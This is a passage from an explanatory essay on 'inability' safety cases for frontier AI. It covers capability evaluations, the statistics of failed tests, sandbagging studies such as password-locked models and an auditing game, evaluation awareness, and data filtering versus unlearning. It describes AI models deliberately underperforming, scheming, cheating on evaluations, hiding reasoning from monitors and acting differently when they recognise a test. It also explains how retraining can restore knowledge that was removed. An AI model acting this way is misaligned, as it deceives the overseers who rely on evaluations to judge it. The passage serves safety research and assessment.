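In Balesni and colleagues' account of the testing, testers draw a graph of the interdependent abilities that lead to a harm, write tasks to measure them, estimate the chance that the model can do each task, and combine those estimates into one for the dangerous ability. In practice, evaluators usually don't write down the graph or the probabilities. Balesni and colleagues say the result depends on four assumptions: the graph includes every relevant ability, the tasks cover the whole graph, the tasks are realistic, and the testers have drawn out close to the system's best possible performance. These largely overlap with the five subclaims, except that Clymer and colleagues also separately address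 what happens after testing.

The graph may be incomplete because there are many ways to cause harm, and stronger models may develop abilities nobody had considered. Consulting a wide range of experts and updating the list would help, but Balesni and colleagues say there is no agreed way to show that a list is complete. Clymer and colleagues accept that testers will miss things and ask only for them to be competitive with the people who might cause harm. This means working out who those people are, what resources they have and how determined they might be. The system might also invent a strategy of its own, so testers should check how well it can plan.

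*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) distinguishes direct inability arguments, in which the model fails at the dangerous task itself, from indirect ones, in which it lacks a skill that the task requires. Realistic tests of manipulation need human participants, so it may be easier to show that a model is poor at planning or at understanding what other people think. The indirect argument holds only if manipulation requires those skills.

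Google DeepMind relied on a premise of this kind in a 2025 safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It argued that to cause severe harm by scheming, an AI would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans and understand its own situation. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six outside reviewers looked for counter-examples. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012, faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million.

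Nobody at either company needed to be stealthy. Only the CrowdStrike case fully counts as severe harm, which the reviewers define as losses above $1 billion. Both cases were accidents, and someone planning such damage might have more to hide. But the cases show that a single change can pass ordinary checks and do enormous damage, which is enough to put the premise in doubt.

Even if the list of abilities is complete, the tests may not cover all of them. Writing good tests for every ability takes a lot of time and money. A developer may leave some out if it is confident that a model that does badly on the existing tests would also do badly on the missing ones, but it is often unclear how ability at one task carries over to another. Balesni and colleagues suggest automating more of the test writing and studying how abilities transfer.

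Safe substitutes for dangerous tasks are hard to make realistic. Clymer and colleagues describe a system that supports itself online, copies itself and accumulates money. Their proxy task is to open an account without help on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. A model that cannot open an account seems unlikely to be able to run a business. Other dangerous tasks are harder to imitate because they take weeks or involve large systems and many people, and some abilities might appear only once millions of people use the model. Larger and more varied sets of tasks, checked by outside experts, would help. Goemans and colleagues also suggest testing whether people can use a model's scores to predict how it will do in untested conditions.

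A proxy task also must not be harder than the dangerous task, because a model that fails the harder task might still be able to do the dangerous one. Barrett and colleagues' checklist of doubts includes the case of a developer that notices its proxy task is particularly difficult and replaces it with an easier one. They list this under confirmation bias, because a developer that hopes its model is safe has a reason to be satisfied with the harder task.

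Elicitation means trying to bring out a system's best performance. A model may fail a test because it cannot do the task or because the testers asked badly, and careful prompting sometimes raises scores a lot. Testers can therefore solve the tasks themselves and train the model on their solutions. Clymer and colleagues call this the gold standard for inability arguments, but they list several ways it can go wrong. The training might fail, there might be too few examples, or the model might be able to do the task by a method that the human solutions don't show. Balesni and colleagues imagine a model that is better at solving hard physics problems by computer simulation than by deriving the answer mathematically. Training it only on derivations may make it less likely to use simulation.

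Goemans and colleagues propose that testers match their effort to the attacker. A short attempt may be enough if the attacker is a beginner, but for a hostile state testers should use the best known methods, including tools such as a web browser, and keep improving them until more work brings little gain. An independent reviewer should then read the record of the tests. Clymer and colleagues caution that researchers do not yet understand well when fine-tuning reveals an ability. A system could also fail the tests on purpose, which is called sandbagging, and these steps might not prevent it.

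A system can also gain a dangerous ability after it has been tested. In one example from Clymer and colleagues, a system that cannot develop biological weapons keeps learning while in use, and hundreds of conversations with biology professors teach it the missing steps. If the weights are public, someone might train the system to develop such weapons. Developers can keep testing after release, which is useful mainly if they can still withdraw the model. They can also forecast what it will be able to do, for instance from how abilities have grown with the computing power used in training.

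### What thirty failures prove

Even if all these assumptions hold, a failed test is weaker evidence of inability than it looks. A model that succeeds at a proxy task one time in twenty has about a 21% chance of failing every one of 30 independent runs.

To see what the result rules out, let p be the model's true success rate. The chance of 30 failures in a row is (1 − p)³⁰. By the usual convention, testers rule out any value of p that would make this chance smaller than 5%, and they can then state the result at 95% confidence. The limit is where (1 − p)³⁰ = 0.05, so

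p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095

The model could therefore have a success rate of up to about 9.5%. A model that unreliable would be useless to most customers, but an attacker may need to succeed only once. At that rate, the chance that 50 attempts all fail is 0.905⁵⁰, or about 0.7%, so at least one would succeed about 99% of the time.

This is the worst case that the tests leave open, and the true rate may well be zero. But the burden of proof is on the developer, so it has to account for the worst case. More testing lowers the limit slowly. After 300 failures in a row, the limit is about 1%, and 50 attempts at that rate would still have an almost 40% chance of at least one success. To be 95% confident that 50 attempts have less than a 5% chance of succeeding at least once, testers would need to see about 2,900 failures in a row.

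The number of attempts to allow for depends on the harm. Someone looking for a security hole can often have software check each answer, so making 50 attempts is easy. Someone following a model's instructions in a laboratory might manage only a few. The calculation accounts only for luck. If attackers have better prompts or tools than the testers had, failures in testing don't limit the attackers' success rate.

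When a model never succeeds at a task, Balesni and colleagues suggest breaking it into smaller steps and estimating the success rate from those. Suppose a task has five steps, and the model succeeds at each one 30% of the time when testers have already done the earlier steps. If the steps are independent, its success rate on the whole task is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. Thirty runs of the whole task would show no success about 93% of the time, while an attacker making 50 attempts would have roughly an 11% chance of succeeding at least once. This estimate depends on how the testers divide up the task, because the model may find a route that skips a step they thought necessary. Balesni and colleagues acknowledge that one method of this kind has drawn published criticism.

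### The margin of safety and how it shrinks

Because of these uncertainties, it matters how badly a model fails. The margin of safety is the distance between what a system can do and the lowest level of ability that would be dangerous. Clymer and colleagues suggest measuring it by testing the model on parts of the dangerous task and on easier versions of it. If a model can only complete a simplified exercise with the security flaw pointed out to it, the margin is the difference in difficulty between that exercise and carrying out a real cyberattack alone. GPT-2 had a very large margin, and Clymer and colleagues thought it unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

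The margin can shrink without any change to the model if people develop better scaffolding. Scaffolding is the software and prompting that people put around a model to get more out of it, such as tools it can use or instructions to reason step by step. Clymer and colleagues note that new scaffolding has already improved language models' abilities substantially, and they expect this to continue. Testers are unlikely to find the best scaffolding for every task before release, because some of it will not exist yet.

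In the five-step example, suppose someone develops scaffolding after release that raises the model's success rate on each step from 30% to 60%. The success rate on the whole task rises from 0.24% to about 7.8% (0.6⁵), 32 times as high. The chance that at least one of 50 attempts succeeds rises from about 11% to about 98%. The developer's tests were accurate when it ran them, and the model hasn't changed, but the inability argument no longer holds.

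A developer can prepare for better scaffolding by requiring a margin large enough to absorb future improvements, or by tracking those improvements and withdrawing the model if it becomes dangerous. Withdrawal works only if the weights are secure, so the second option relies on a restraint again. Goemans and colleagues recommend setting low limits for acceptable scores and watching public leaderboards for new scaffolding, although they note that some people have reasons to keep their improvements secret. The margin needed depends on how much scaffolding will improve while the model is in use, which the developer can only forecast.

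The AI Security Institute, a UK government body that helped write the cyber template, says in its post *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* that confidence should fall as test results approach the danger threshold. A small error in the tests or the threshold makes no difference for a model far below it, but could change the conclusion for a model just under it. The Institute expects developers of models near the threshold to need other arguments too, such as that safeguards prevent misuse.

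### The objection from safety engineering

Some safety engineers think that AI developers use the term "safety case" without following the method. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) compares proposed safety cases for frontier AI with the practice of older industries. In those industries, engineers start the case when they start the design and update it until they retire the system. They identify hazards, remove those they can, reduce the rest, and record who has accepted the remaining risk. Most of the AI cases are written for a finished model, and their argument is that it is safe to release because testers found nothing wrong.

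Feakins and colleagues draw a comparison with aircraft, which are safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout their development. Test flights without a crash are only one step of many. They warn of "paper safety", where a safety case becomes a document that approves a decision someone has already made. They also criticise the cyber template because Goemans and colleagues place evidence directly under the claim about novel attacks, without arguing why the evidence supports it.

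The aircraft comparison fits inability arguments less well than other kinds. Every airliner can kill its passengers, so engineers have to explain why it won't. If a model lacks the ability to do a certain harm, it hardly matters how the company built it. But developers don't usually design this limit into a model, and they spend heavily to make the next one more capable. The outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's case called this a fundamental concern. Situational awareness and some of the qualities behind stealth also make a product more useful, so the company would be working to add the abilities whose absence made the model safe. The reviewers wanted the case to state what behaviour would show that the case no longer held.

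Writing the case at the end also affects how people reason. Barrett and colleagues point out that a developer building a case for its own system wants to reach a particular conclusion and may interpret the evidence to fit it. They recommend that other people, including outsiders, try to break the argument. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) warns that a company under pressure to release quickly, with AI tools writing some of the documents, could produce a safety case that reads well but that none of its decision-makers understands.

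Goemans and colleagues had already conceded that their template was imperfect and concerned only the decision to release, but they argued that even an imperfect case makes the reasoning more rigorous. The AI Security Institute goes further, saying that anyone who uses ability tests to show that a system is safe is already making an inability argument, even if they don't write it down. Writing it down makes it easier to find exactly where people disagree and to see how the argument could fail for a more capable system.

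This is a good answer to someone who would rather have no safety cases at all. Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whom Feakins and colleagues discuss, comes close to that view, since he thinks safety cases harm people's reasoning and developers should focus on collecting evidence. It is a weaker answer to Feakins and colleagues, who want fuller cases that start earlier. A rough case could also reassure people more than it should. Still, the review of Google DeepMind's case supports writing the argument down, because the reviewers could look for counter-examples to the premise about stealth only after the company had published it.

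## When a system could hide what it can do

An inability argument is supposed to hold regardless of the system's goals, but most of the evidence for it comes from tests that the system fails. A system can fail because it can't do the task or because it is sandbagging, that is, failing on purpose. A developer who can't rule out sandbagging doesn't know whether the system failed because it was unable to do the task.

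### What it means to be able

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, adapted an old idea from the philosophy of human action. Roughly, a model can do something if it would reliably succeed when it tried. They count a model as trying to add two numbers if adding is the best explanation of what it wrote, whether or not it has a will.

Harding and Sharadin's running example is Kevin, who can tell Ming vases from forgeries. He may get some wrong in a badly lit room, but he still has the skill. Similarly, a clumsy prompt may make a model do badly at something it can do. To count a model as having an ability, they therefore require only that it succeed reliably, when it tries, under some set of conditions.

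Harding and Sharadin also propose a way to check whether a model tried. Suppose it answers 57 when asked for 23 + 34. If the evaluator changes 23 to 24, the answer should change. If the evaluator instead asks for "the sum of 23 and 34", the answer should stay the same. A model told to answer 57 to everything would get the first question right but still answer 57 after the number changed. Evaluators discard answers that fail this check and judge the model on the rest. If they have to discard nearly everything, Harding and Sharadin advise caution about any conclusion and suggest examining the model's internal states.

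On this account, a failure is evidence of inability only if the model was trying. The same applies to refusals, because training a model to refuse makes it try less often but usually doesn't affect how well it does when it tries.

Harding and Sharadin raise a difficulty. Suppose this training worked so perfectly that no prompt could ever get the model to attempt hate speech. Most people would say the model had lost the ability, yet it may still be true that it would succeed if it tried. Philosophers discuss a human version in which a woman could dance, except that trying makes her so nervous that she flails about. One fix is to count only actions that are practically available to the model, meaning actions it has some real likelihood of taking. This helps a developer only if the model is just as likely to act after release as it was during the tests.

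Harding and Sharadin's check was not designed to catch a model that gets things wrong on purpose. Suppose a model works out each sum correctly and then adds one. It answers 58 to 23 + 34, 59 to 24 + 34, and 58 again when the evaluator rewords the first question. It passes both parts of the check, so an evaluator could count every answer as an honest attempt and conclude that the model can't add. Anyone would soon notice an error this regular, but deliberate mistakes that resemble those of an ordinary weak model would be much harder to spot. Harding and Sharadin accept that behaviour alone can't distinguish between two explanations that predict the same behaviour in all conditions.

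### How goals get back into the argument

The step from failed tests to a claim of inability depends on the system's goals.

Suppose a reviewer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a dangerous ability. A model without the ability always fails the tests, and a model that has it and tries to pass fails only 1% of the time. If the model fails and the reviewer is sure it tried, the chance that it has the ability drops to 0.005 ÷ 0.505, or about 1%.

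Now suppose the reviewer thinks there is a 20% chance that a model with the ability would sandbag, which is a guess about the model's goals. The chance that such a model fails is 0.2 + (0.8 × 0.01), or 20.8%. After a failure, the chance that the model has the ability is 0.104 ÷ 0.604, or about 17%. More tests of the same kind barely help, because a sandbagging model fails every time. Even if the tests never missed the ability in an honest model, the figure would be 0.1 ÷ 0.6, still almost 17%. To lower it much further, the reviewer has to learn whether the model would sandbag, or find a test that works even if it would.

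A developer who takes failed tests at face value assumes that the AI can't hide its thoughts. This assumption carries little risk with a very weak system, which couldn't plan a deliberate failure. In 2001, Yudkowsky advised assuming instead that an AI can hide its thoughts.

A model can underperform without planning to. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) lists several other causes. A dishonest developer could train a model to fail dangerous capability evaluations. A developer could try to remove a dangerous ability but only suppress it. Training a model not to refuse could remove the open refusals but leave it quietly giving worse answers. In the last two cases nobody intends the underperformance, but the tests are just as misleading.

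### Three replies

Balesni and colleagues set out three ways to argue that a system isn't sandbagging.

One reply is that the system can't hide its abilities. To sandbag on its own initiative, a system has to realise that the test result will affect what happens to it, and then act on that. Balesni and colleagues count this as part of scheming reasoning. If tests show that a system can't reason this way at all, its failure on a biology test, for example, is more likely to reflect a real lack of ability. This reply uses a simpler inability as evidence for another. It doesn't cover a model that someone else trained to underperform, which Balesni and colleagues left out of scope.

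They concede in a footnote that developers can't use the reply when testing for the abilities that sandbagging requires. Suppose a developer tests a model for scheming. A model that can't scheme will fail, but one that can might also fail deliberately, to avoid the closer supervision that passing would bring. If the developer answers that the model can't sandbag, the evidence for this is the same failed test. The developer can use the model's inability to scheme to support the biology result, but needs other evidence for that inability.

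For an early model such as GPT-2, that could simply be knowledge of how limited it was. For later models, Balesni and colleagues suggest avoiding large untested jumps in general ability. Developers would test at regular intervals, for instance of computing power used in training, and run extra tests on intermediate models if a new design improved faster than expected. If larger models usually score higher on a dangerous capability evaluation and the newest one scores lower or no better, the developer should investigate. This works only if abilities grow predictably and the models are otherwise comparable. Some abilities seem to appear suddenly, and if a model gained the ability to sandbag in one jump, the earlier testing methods could be insufficient.

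Another reply is that the developer can monitor the system's written reasoning during the test for any intention to underperform. This relies on a restraint, because the monitor has to work even if the system tries to evade it. It also relies on a simpler inability, because the system must be unable to scheme where the monitor can't see it. Balesni and colleagues distinguish reasoning that a monitor can easily read, reasoning that the system disguises in its output, and reasoning that it does without writing anything visible. They thought that disguised reasoning would make monitoring much harder to rely on, and that reasoning with no visible output would make it impossible with the methods of 2024.

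The last reply is to prevent sandbagging with the same fine-tuning on good solutions that testers use to bring out a model's best performance. A model that does well on training problems of the same kind as the test would find it hard to feign ignorance afterwards. If this works, the testers don't need to know the model's goals or trust a monitor. But Balesni and colleagues list conditions that it must meet:

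- The model can't resist the training. In theory, a model might manipulate its own training so that the ability stays hidden, which researchers call gradient hacking. Balesni and colleagues thought that this might be far beyond the systems of 2024.
- The demonstrations come from a source at least as capable as the model really is. If they come from another model that is sandbagging, they teach a lower standard.
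- The training problems match the test closely. This is easy to arrange for multiple-choice questions. It may not be feasible for a long task, where each of the model's own steps takes it further from the examples it trained on. A capable model might notice the difference and start to underperform again.

All three replies therefore depend at some point on the system being unable to do something, whether that is sandbagging, hiding its reasoning or resisting its training.

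### What evaluators could recover

Training has the best experimental support of the three, at least on models that researchers made to underperform. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) provided early evidence in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They trained open models, most with about seven billion parameters, to perform far below their real ability. They could reverse this, so they knew how well each model could really do. They then tried to restore the ability through further training, without using what they knew about how to reverse the underperformance.

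The main tests covered writing code, solving maths problems, explaining errors in code, and answering multiple-choice questions. When the model had to write a long answer, a single good demonstration often recovered most of its ability. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because each one carries so little information. The models never fully recovered their ability to explain errors in code, probably because they couldn't imitate the reference answers well.

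Poor demonstrations recovered less of the model's hidden ability, however many there were. When the demonstrations came from a weaker model, the trained model did better than its teacher but often stayed far below its full ability. Greenblatt and colleagues pointed out that Anthropic had tested its Claude 3 model for dangerous abilities by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. Their result makes that kind of test weaker evidence of what a model can do.

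They also tried the case where nobody can supply good answers but testers can recognise them. They rewarded the model for correct answers and trained it repeatedly on its successes. This recovered most of the ability in code and in explaining errors, provided that the model's visible answers were good enough to begin with. In maths, the visible answers were so bad that the model rarely produced anything to reward, and the results were worse. Testers would likely face the same problem with a dangerous ability that no human has, since nobody could write the demonstrations.

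Greenblatt and colleagues tested their own methods on their own models. Taylor and colleagues, most of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, later ran a harder test as a contest between two teams. A red team prepared five models, two that underperformed on at least one set of tasks and three that were honest. It gave some models odd habits, such as using double negatives or switching languages, so that evaluators couldn't treat every oddity as a sign of sandbagging. A blue team of three or four people had to identify the two sandbaggers.

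In the first phase the blue team had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, try different prompts and inspect the models' internal activity, but could not train them. It classified one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three honest models, and in its report it called one of the sandbaggers, code-named Cedar, "the only model that should be deployed". One of the honest models was a weak model padded to look larger. The blue team expected more from a model of that apparent size and put the chance that it was sandbagging at 95%. The rules rewarded confident answers, so Taylor and colleagues think the blue team probably exaggerated its figures.

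The blue team inspected the models' internal activity with probes, which are simple classifiers trained to detect signs of deception. The probes did better than the team's final verdict suggests, giving consistently high scores only to Cedar. But double negatives also set them off, and the team didn't trust them enough to overrule its other evidence. Monitoring written reasoning would not have helped, because the red team had trained the models directly to underperform, so they had no need to reason about it. Taylor and colleagues think a model that had to work out for itself when and how to sandbag might be easier to catch.

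In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. It would fine-tune a model repeatedly on a single correct solution written by a stronger model. Cedar's scores rose sharply on task after task, and the blue team raised its estimate that Cedar was sandbagging from 25% to 96%. It also cleared one of the honest models. But it wrongly cleared the other sandbagger, code-named Oak, which it had correctly suspected in the first phase. In total, it judged two of the five models correctly.

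Oak underperformed only on hacking exercises. The blue team ran out of time to train it on those, and training it on other tasks made no difference. After the contest, Taylor and colleagues trained Oak on the hacking exercises, and a single demonstration raised its score on them by about 35 percentage points. In 2024, Greenblatt and colleagues had found that training on one subject usually recovered hidden ability in others, but did little when the model wasn't hiding anything in the subject it trained on, which was Oak's situation. A developer that wants to rule out one dangerous ability therefore needs demonstrations of something very close to it, and can't count on training the model on harmless tasks.

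Oak's 35-point gain on the hacking exercises also overstated how much ability it had been hiding. With its full ability restored, Oak scored only 13 points higher, so much of the gain must have come from the training. Training also improved honest models. One gained 10 points on difficult science questions, and the blue team wrongly continued to suspect it.

For an inability argument, this matters less than it did for the blue team. The blue team had to say which models were sandbagging, but a developer only needs an estimate of ability that isn't too low. If training slightly raises the score of a model that wasn't sandbagging, the developer overestimates its ability, which is the safer error, though a harmless model may then seem closer to a capability threshold than it is. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that, for now, developers train models on the test task to remove any sandbagging,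 whether or not they can detect it. They still want better detection, because it matters whether a system has been trying to mislead its developers.

Every sandbagging model in the contest reached its full performance after training on one correct demonstration of the task, though Oak did so only in the later analysis. This is encouraging, but both sandbaggers came from the same base model, there was only one blue team, and the tasks had clear right answers. For open-ended work such as research, a perfect demonstration may not exist. Training could reward good results instead, but a model could underperform so consistently that it never produces any.

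Neither study tested a model that was underperforming for its own reasons. Taylor and colleagues warn that such a model might adapt to attempts to draw out its abilities. It might also perform well when it suspected it was in training and sandbag elsewhere. Their findings count more strongly against underperformance that a developer has caused, on purpose or by accident, than against the scheming system that worried Balesni and colleagues.

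### Knowing that it is a test

A system that underperforms only in tests must be able to tell when it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. In September 2025, OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research published joint work on hidden misalignment. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that controlled tests found behaviour consistent with scheming in frontier models from across the industry. The two organisations also tried a training method to reduce this behaviour. Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) reports that the method reduced it significantly but did not eliminate it, and that the models' growing ability to recognise the tests complicated the results. In one experimental training run at OpenAI, evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6%.

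These tests measured how models were disposed to behave, so evaluation awareness is most directly a problem for trustworthiness arguments, because a model may behave well when it has recognised the test. A model that recognises a test will not necessarily choose to fail it. But developers making an inability argument could once assume that a model did not know it was being tested, and now they have to check.

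A model can also score well by cheating instead of doing the task. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In June 2026, METR put the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated. METR did not consider the figures robust.

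Harding and Sharadin's account helps to explain why there is no single right way to score a run in which a model cheats. A model that cheats is aiming at the score instead of the task, so the run is not an attempt at the task. Counting it as a success credits the model with an ability it hasn't shown, while counting it as a failure assumes that the model couldn't have done the work honestly, which nobody knows. Discarding the run is consistent with this account, but if a model cheats mostly on the hardest tasks, the remaining runs reveal little about the limit of its ability, which an inability argument needs to establish.

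## Inability produced on purpose by removing knowledge or skills

Developers usually discover that a model is unable to do a dangerous task by training it to be as useful as possible and then testing it. A developer could also cause the inability on purpose by leaving dangerous material out of the training data, training a finished model to lose what it has learned, or building a system that does only one narrow job.

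Deliberately removing knowledge or skills can help with sandbagging. If a developer knows that a model was never trained on virology, the developer has reason to expect it to fail a virology test even if it tries to pass. That reason is stronger the more thoroughly the developer removed the ability and the harder it is for someone to restore.

### Unlearning after training

Language models get most of their knowledge in pretraining, the first stage of their training. Unlearning is an attempt to remove some of that knowledge afterwards. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan et al., 2024) provided a test of dangerous knowledge and a method for removing it. Later researchers have used both as standards of comparison.

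WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. For its biology part, experts wrote multiple-choice questions about facts that are harmless in themselves but related to biological weapons. The removal method, RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), trains the model so that its internal activity moves towards a random pattern when it reads text on the unwanted subject. The training is also meant to keep the activity as it was when the model reads other text.

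Later tests found that the knowledge comes back quickly. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a safe stand-in for a dangerous subject. They trained models on medical papers after RMU and measured how much text the models needed to predict such papers as well as an ordinary model. The RMU models started much worse than models pretrained on data with most of the medical content filtered out, but they improved almost immediately. At the largest size, 1.8 billion parameters, the RMU model needed only a thirteenth as much medical text as the most resistant filtered model.

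*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier researchers who concluded that further training usually adds a thin "wrapper" over a model's abilities and leaves the abilities in place. The paper also reports tests of circuit breaking, a method related to unlearning that scrambles how a model processes harmful text. Further training on encyclopedia articles unrelated to biology soon undid it. Unlearning therefore looks more like refusal training than like never having learned the material.

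### Leaving the material out

O'Brien and colleagues tried to stop the model from learning the material in the first place. They pretrained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models read), with and without a filter. For the filter, another language model extracted a list of suspicious terms from 24,453 documents related to biological threats. A program then searched the training documents for these terms and flagged about 8% of the documents. The strictest version of the filter removed every flagged document. A milder version sent some of them to a small classifier, which restored those it judged harmless. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

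O'Brien and colleagues had to fix the WMDP biology test before they could measure the effect of filtering, because always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for guessing. They dropped questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone, and made a harder version in which the model judges each answer separately. On the harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance. These models showed no apparent loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense or reading.

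Anthropic reported a similar experiment in the same month, with a smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed material about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data of a medium-sized model. Its accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing scores 25%, so its advantage over chance fell from 8.7 points to 5.8, the 33% reduction they report. But even the unfiltered model barely beat guessing, so the experiment is weak evidence about models that know a lot.

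Chen and colleagues found that a classifier can be good at recognising harmful text and still make a bad filter. One of their classifiers scored highest on examples written by a language model, but when they added it to the pretraining filter as a second check, the trained model's score on the dangerous questions went up slightly. They suspect this happened because real documents differ from the invented ones. A classifier's accuracy doesn't show what a model will learn, so a developer has to train a model on the filtered data and test it.

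Removing whole documents is also imprecise, since a harmless page can contain a dangerous passage. Rathi and Radford note that GPT-2 learned some basic French from phrases scattered through English documents, so they filtered individual tokens instead. Their largest model then predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power, compared with about 1/30 when they removed whole documents. Both methods had a larger effect on larger models. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored near chance.

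Outsiders can rarely check how well a company has filtered its training data. O'Brien and colleagues found that several developers mentioned filtering, but none explained precisely what it had removed, how much, or how it had measured the result. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing personal data and sexual content, and leaves tailored detection of individual harms for later. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that filtering is also costly and error-prone, partly because the same text can be harmful in one context and not in another.

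### Putting the knowledge back

An attacker who has a model's weights can train it on the material the developer removed. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with up to 10,000 training steps on 305 million tokens of text related to biological threats. Their filtered models resisted this training better than models with unlearning-style safeguards in all but one comparison, and by more than a factor of ten overall.

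They did not think this was enough, writing that in absolute terms it is "not a very large amount" of training. Anyone able to run 100 steps almost certainly has the equipment and skill to run thousands. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that an attacker who already has a suitable dataset could undo this filter for under $100.

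The dataset may be the harder part. O'Brien and colleagues note that Li and colleagues spent over $200,000 making the WMDP data and questions, and that truly dangerous material would take more expertise to collect. If so, the filter helps by requiring expert knowledge that the attacker lacks. But nobody has measured how good the data must be for the retraining to work.

A developer might also make the model harder to teach. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed medical documents from pretraining. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. They compared this suppression with filtering alone and with RMU applied to an already filtered model. The table shows how many millions of tokens of medical text each model needed to match an unfiltered one.

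| Method | 113 million parameters | 1,030 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Filtering tokens | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| Filtering documents, then RMU | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Filtering documents, with suppression | 0.39 | 2.09 |

At the larger size, suppression multiplied the attacker's work by about 20. Yet 2.09 million tokens is about 0.01% of the roughly 20 billion the model had trained on. The measure is also narrow, since a model can learn to predict medical papers before it can answer medical questions. On medical questions, the suppressed model still did worse than the filtered one at the end of the attack.

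These results qualify the finding that filtering works better at scale. Larger models lose more from filtering, relative to what they would otherwise have known, but they don't necessarily take longer to retrain. In the table, the amount of text needed to undo document filtering fell slightly as the model grew ninefold. Maiwald and colleagues found the opposite in protein models, where larger models took more retraining to restore.

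### Putting the knowledge in the prompt

Someone who can't retrain a model can still give it the missing material to read. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions written from the abstracts of biology papers, and their filtered models did well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Circuit breaking made models bad at using the abstract, but no defence they tried withstood an attack that combined retraining with a passage in the prompt.

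They suggest that this matters less than it seems, because a person who can find the right passage hardly needs the model. That is a fair reply for their own test, since they wrote the questions so that a non-expert could answer them with the abstract in hand. But the test shows only that filtered models can answer questions from a text they are given, not whether they could do what a specialist does with fifty papers, such as noticing which results conflict and working out a step that appears in none of them. A filtered model that could do this would greatly help a non-expert, so the filter would not have made it safe. An inability argument has to hold in any realistic setting, and for an agent that includes having access to a search engine.

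Filtering may still make restraints work better. Rathi and Radford suggest that a model without the filtered knowledge would have to reason about the subject at length in writing, which would give a monitor more to catch. They also tested whether a model must understand a subject to recognise requests it should refuse. After token filtering and refusal training, their model refused medical questions twice as often as an unfiltered model, with no notable rise in refusals of ordinary questions. The model trained with whole documents removed refused ordinary questions nearly as often as medical ones.

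### Competence and the ability to learn

A model that lacks a skill can often acquire it through retraining or prompting. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, Drexler (2019) argued that discussions of advanced AI confuse competence (what a system can do) with learning (how it comes to do more). People learn from the work they do, but AI systems can act without learning. Developers can collect the experience of many copies, use it to train an improved version separately, test that version, and only then install it.

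Drexler proposed building AI as a collection of services instead of a single general agent. One system might translate documents and another design aircraft, and developing new systems would also be a service. Each system can be excellent at its job and still have no way to extend its own abilities. Its inability is more secure than that of a model that lacks a skill today but learns quickly. Current language models fall between these two cases, because they can use new information in a prompt without any change to their weights.

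Someone also has to keep the two separate. If a company decides never to retrain a translation system on its conversations, that decision is a restraint, and it stops applying once someone else has the weights.

A narrow system's one job may also be the dangerous one. Maiwald and colleagues studied small models that work only with protein sequences. Biologists use such models in research and usually publish them with open weights. The researchers pretrained versions of up to 3 billion parameters without any viral proteins. These filtered models did worse than unfiltered ones on viral proteins and almost exactly as well on others. Retraining on the missing sequences restored nearly all of the lost ability and cost under $80 in computing time, even for the largest model. Most of the data an attacker would need is public.

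An inability argument for each part of a system also doesn't cover the whole system. Drexler expected his services together to cover nearly every task a general agent could do, and he warned that they could empower bad actors and help people build dangerous agents. Clymer and colleagues ask developers to assess each subsystem alone and then look for harms that arise when subsystems interact. Two subsystems might together be able to plan an attack and write the code for it, even if neither could do both alone.

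### Whether removal is a restraint

Removing knowledge or skills is a form of what Bostrom called stunting. Developers impose it, as they do restraints, but a restraint blocks the use of an ability the model still has, whereas successful filtering leaves the model without the ability.

The retraining experiments offer a way to tell whether a developer has removed a skill or only restrained it. If the model recovers the skill much faster than a similar model could learn it from scratch, some of it was probably still there. RMU does badly on this test, since models that had learned medicine and then unlearned it caught up sooner than models trained on filtered data. Filtering comes closer to real inability. Suppression during pretraining goes further, because it makes the model harder to teach than one that never learned the subject. In Drexler's terms, it weakens the ability to learn one subject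 as well as competence in it.

Yudkowsky's objections to restraints also apply, in a different form, to removing skills. He expected a self-improving AI to discard prohibitions. A missing skill is more like a sorting algorithm, which such an AI would reinvent. If a skill would serve the system's goals, the system has a reason to regain it. Filtering can therefore produce lasting inability in a system that doesn't direct its own learning, but it would only delay the kind of AI Yudkowsky had in mind from acquiring the skill.

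### Does usefulness bring dangerous abilities?

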